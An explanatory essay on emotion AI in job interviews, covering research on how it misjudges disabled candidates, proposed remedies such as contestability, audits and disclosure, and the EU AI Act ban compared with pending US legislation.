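Emotion AI is especially likely to misjudge people whose faces or voices differ from those in its training data. In the 2023 vendor study, Roemmich and colleagues write that facial emotion recognition performs poorly on people with facial disfigurement, facial paralysis or Down syndrome. They add that blind people may not make eye contact with the camera and deaf people may struggle to hear the questions.

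The researchers took these examples from earlier work and didn't test any vendor's software on disabled people. The examples also describe different problems. Software that mistakes a still face for a bored one infers the wrong emotion. A deaf candidate who can't hear a recorded question has an access problem. Captions could solve that problem, which would remain even if the software inferred no emotions.

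### What 19 disabled job-seekers feared

Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, 11 of them in focus groups and eight individually. Nine had done an AI interview. The researchers showed participants a HireVue marketing video, then explained how such systems measure faces and voices, and then how they turn measurements of qualities such as excitement into a suitability score. They paused after each step to ask for reactions.

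The researchers group the objections under four findings. The one most relevant to emotion inference is that the software favors normative traits, those that fit a narrow idea of how a good candidate looks and sounds. A participant who struggles with eye contact, and whose tone doesn't always match what they mean, expected that "AI would dock me points for those autistic traits". Some participants described masking their disabilities in interviews by rehearsing answers and controlling their gestures and tone. They expected the harm to depend on the disability. Scoring voices would hurt someone with a speech impairment, but perhaps not a wheelchair user who speaks typically.

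The finding about information asymmetry is mostly about recorded interviews, where no interviewer is present. Participants had used ordinary interviews to judge whether a workplace would suit them. One, who has cerebral palsy, noticed whether interviewers offered the elevator as well as the stairs. Another watched how they reacted to her guide dog. The recorded format was also difficult for a participant with dyslexia, who found it hard to answer on the spot, and for one with brain fog, who needed to be able to ask what a question meant. These problems would remain even if a recruiter watched every recording and no software scored it.

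The findings about autonomy and privacy are mixed. Participants disliked being unable to ask an employer about sick leave, for instance, which is again a problem with the interview format. They also feared that software would detect a disability they had chosen not to disclose. Such detection could use the same facial and vocal data as emotion inference, though it is a different task. Participants also worried about who would store and use the recordings, as did the 14 job-seekers in the 2024 study, but this concern applies to any recorded interview.

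Kameswaran and colleagues state that platforms like HireVue have automated disability detection, but acknowledge that how it works is unclear. They gave participants a scenario in which AI like HireVue's analyzes facial expressions and vocal cues, although HireVue says it stopped analyzing both by 2022. Participants may therefore have been reacting to a product that HireVue no longer sold.

None of the nine who had done AI interviews had any success with them. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because if one applicant in ten normally gets through and each of the nine had applied once, there would be a 39 percent chance of all nine failing.

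The sample also leaves most of the vendor study's examples untested. Four participants were blind or had low vision, but none had done an AI interview. The participant list includes nobody identified as deaf or as having Down syndrome or a facial difference.

### Letting candidates see and correct inferences

Roemmich and colleagues propose that vendors show candidates the information their software generates about them and let candidates correct inferences they believe are wrong. This ability to see, challenge and correct a system's inferences is called contestability. Candidates can't correct an inference they have never seen, and they may know that a vendor measures their "soft skills" without knowing that it infers their emotions to do so.

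If candidates could see what emotion AI inferred about them, they could also judge whether they want to work for an employer that values a constant smile. If enough of them shared their scores, an advocacy group could look for patterns that no single candidate would notice.

Correction is harder. A candidate whose file has the wrong graduation year can send a copy of the diploma, but a candidate whom the software labels unenthusiastic can only insist that she is enthusiastic, which every applicant has a reason to say. If the employer accepts all such corrections, every applicant will be rated enthusiastic and the score will be useless. If it decides case by case, it needs better evidence of the candidate's feelings than the software had, which would make the software unnecessary.

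The researchers admit that their proposal doesn't address how emotion AI shapes social norms and excludes people who don't express emotion in the expected way. A candidate could correct her own label, but the assumption that enthusiastic people smile would still apply to everyone else. They offer the proposal as a minimum because the software is already in use. They don't advocate using emotion AI in hiring, and they "fully support regulation to limit its development and use".

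### How five remedies would affect one candidate

Suppose a candidate for the call-center job has facial paralysis. The software scores her enthusiasm out of 100 from her words, voice and face, and averages the three. She gets 90 for her words, 84 for her voice and 30 for her face, so her overall score is 68. The employer considers only people who score above 75. Without the face score, her average would be 87.

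Notice means the employer tells her beforehand that software will score her face for enthusiasm. If she does the interview as planned, her score is still 68, but she knows enough to withdraw or ask for a different assessment.

With access, the applicant sees her score of 30, the label "unenthusiastic" and the cut-off. She is still rejected, but she has evidence for a complaint and knows that her answers weren't the problem.

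A candidate with facial paralysis disputes her face score, and the employer removes it. Her overall score rises to 87, which helps only if the job is still open. The correction applies only to her, so the next candidate with facial paralysis will also get a 30.

Before the interview, a disabled applicant can ask the employer to turn off face scoring or have a person interview her. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) already requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants. But she has to know that she needs an accommodation, and asking for one usually means disclosing her disability. Kameswaran and colleagues suggest letting all candidates choose which data to share, such as their words but not their faces. She could then opt out of face scoring without explaining why, but if very few others did, opting out could reveal her disability.

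A legal ban on inferring emotions from faces and voices would stop the employer from calculating the 30 or the 84 for anyone. She wouldn't have to know about the software, disclose anything or complain. But a recruiter who watches her recording could still think she was unenthusiastic.

### What Andalibi and her colleagues propose

In 2023, Roemmich and colleagues called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against vendors under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. EPIC had taken its complaint about HireVue to the same agency in 2019. The researchers argue that vendors are deceptive because they call their software unbiased without addressing its biases and rely on pseudoscience. They also consider it unfair that vendors exclude candidates through scores the candidates can't see and exploit the emotions of those who get hired.

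The deception case is easier to make but would achieve less, because a vendor could delete the word "unbiased" from its website and keep selling the same product. An unfairness case could challenge the product itself, but the statute requires the FTC to prove a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Candidates can hardly avoid an inference they don't know about, and vendors have little evidence that emotion scores bring benefits. To prove that the software injured people, the FTC would need more evidence than a study of websites can provide.

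Andalibi goes further in her 2025 Interactions article, arguing that US law should treat emotion data as sensitive whether a person states a feeling or software infers it, and whether or not the data identifies anyone. This would cover data from text as well as faces. But privacy laws often let companies use sensitive data with the person's consent, and a job applicant who needs the work can't easily refuse. Andalibi writes that it is unclear how to ensure meaningful consent to emotion AI.

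That may be why she also wants emotional privacy to be a civil right. She builds on the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron's argument that intimate privacy, which covers people's bodies, health and relationships, should be a civil right. Such a right could protect candidates even if they had clicked "I agree", though its effect would depend on the exceptions lawmakers allowed.

Andalibi's proposal on patents is more unusual. The US Patent and Trademark Office requires inventions to be useful, and she wants it to ask applicants how they evaluated their technology, on which populations and with what results. She also wants the office to regulate such audits and request them before deployment, as the Food and Drug Administration does. This evidence would be useful, since nearly half of the 86 applications that Boyd and Andalibi read didn't describe their training examples. But a patent lets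 its holder stop others from using an invention. A company can sell software without one, so refusing a patent wouldn't keep a bad product off the market and might make it easier for competitors to copy.

Andalibi wants US rules to follow the EU's ban on emotion AI in workplaces and schools, and to extend to other areas, such as health care. When the University of Michigan School of Information announced the results of her 2025 survey with Ingber, she said, "Emotion AI and emotion data should be regulated in the United States." The survey shows that many people are uneasy about the technology, but lawmakers can't determine from unease alone whether to ban it or require disclosure.

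### What the EU ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to employers as well as vendors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025).

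The European Commission reads the ban as covering job candidates. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission interprets "workplace" in its guidelines to include everything from recruitment to dismissal. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) also says that the ban covers candidates and employees on probation.

CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists examples from the guidelines. Using emotion recognition during recruitment is prohibited, but inferring emotions from written text is not, because the text isn't biometric data. Adoreboard, one of the 229 vendors, advertised software that finds "over 24 emotions from any text", and an employer could apparently still run it on cover letters. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers transcripts, which are text but come from a recording of the candidate's voice. HireVue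 has a further defense because its current scoring rates competencies and the company doesn't claim to infer emotions.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur states on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could take a different view of candidates or text.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, the date set in the AI Act's original timetable, which SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces. Andalibi's article gives the date as August 1, 2024, which is when the Act as a whole entered into force, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The Commission published its guidelines on February 4, 2025. The 2026 regulation amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but its explanation of that change doesn't mention emotion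 recognition.

Kameswaran and colleagues recommend EU law as a model for the United States, but they overstate its reach when they describe it as prohibiting the "sorting and categorization of job seekers". Lewis Silkin points out that most AI systems used in the workplace are unlikely to be prohibited. Employers in the EU can still use software to rank candidates, as long as it avoids prohibited practices.

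### US rules in December 2026

The United States appears to have no federal law specifically on emotion AI in hiring, though general laws such as the ADA and the FTC Act still apply. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of how US policymakers treat AI that may be unable to do what its makers claim, found only one substantive discussion of emotion AI in Congress after a 2020 hearing. In 2023 Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science" and supported the EU's proposed ban.

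In June 2026, Senator Edward Markey and colleagues introduced two bills that would cover job applicants as well as workers. Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace* describes both. The No Robot Bosses Act would require employers to tell applicants before software processes their applications, and to say what data it uses, what characteristics it measures and how to appeal. Applicants could opt out and have a person review them. Employers would also have to assess their systems every year and publish redacted summaries.

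*Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026) says the bill would prohibit employers from relying on automated systems for decisions such as hiring. Biometric Update reports a weaker rule, which would bar employers from relying "predominantly" on such systems but doesn't define how much human involvement would be enough. A recruiter who approves the software's shortlist in a few seconds might satisfy that rule.

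The Stop Spying Bosses Act would give people access to their data and at least seven days to review and correct the information behind a decision. It would also ban employers from using data to predict emotions "unrelated to a worker's job". That ban might not help the candidate with facial paralysis, because a call center would argue that enthusiasm is related to the job.

Neither bill was close to becoming law. Both were still in Senate committees in late summer, according to LegiScan's pages on them, *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) and *US SB4831* (2026). They will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

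A few states and cities have their own rules. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in 2020, required employers to notify applicants, explain how the AI works and get consent before using it to analyze video interviews. New York's rules on automated hiring tools address discrimination by race, ethnicity and sex, but Kameswaran and colleagues criticize them for not explicitly protecting disabled people.

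### The case for disclosure and audits over a ban

The best argument against relying on a ban is that vendors could try to avoid it by renaming what they score. They already use vague terms such as "soft skills", and a vendor could relabel its enthusiasm score "communication style" and deny that it infers emotion. A rule requiring employers to disclose every input and every characteristic they score, and to test the results for bias, leaves less room for this. It also covers transcript scoring, which can harm a candidate with a speech impairment even if it infers no emotion.

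Supporters of disclosure can add that a ban sends candidates back to human interviewers, who may be no fairer. One participant in the 2026 study, who has a mobility disability, said interviewers had repeatedly focused on his back instead of the job. Software can be tested on thousands of recordings and then corrected, which is much harder with a recruiter. A ban would also end the tests that might show whether some future system treats disabled people better than recruiters do.

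But ordinary audits work badly for rare disabilities. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants, ten of whom have facial paralysis, and half of all applicants pass the software's cut-off. If only two of the ten pass, their pass rate is 20 percent, far below four-fifths of the overall rate. Yet if the software treated them like everyone else, two or fewer would still pass about 5 percent of the time, so the auditor couldn't be sure that anything was wrong. Most employers have far fewer applicants, and few employers will know which applicants have the condition.

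A better audit would compare the scores of people with and without facial paralysis who record the same scripted answers. Kameswaran and colleagues propose that employers work with oversight boards of disabled people on regular audits, and these boards could help design such a test. If the software scored people with facial paralysis much lower, the vendor would have to fix it or stop scoring faces.

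The case for disclosure and audits is strongest for transcript scoring, which some evidence supports and the EU's ban may not cover. It is much weaker for emotion scores from faces and voices. No good evidence shows that these scores predict job performance, so employers would lose little from a ban, while under an audit rule disabled candidates would be harmed by errors until someone found them.
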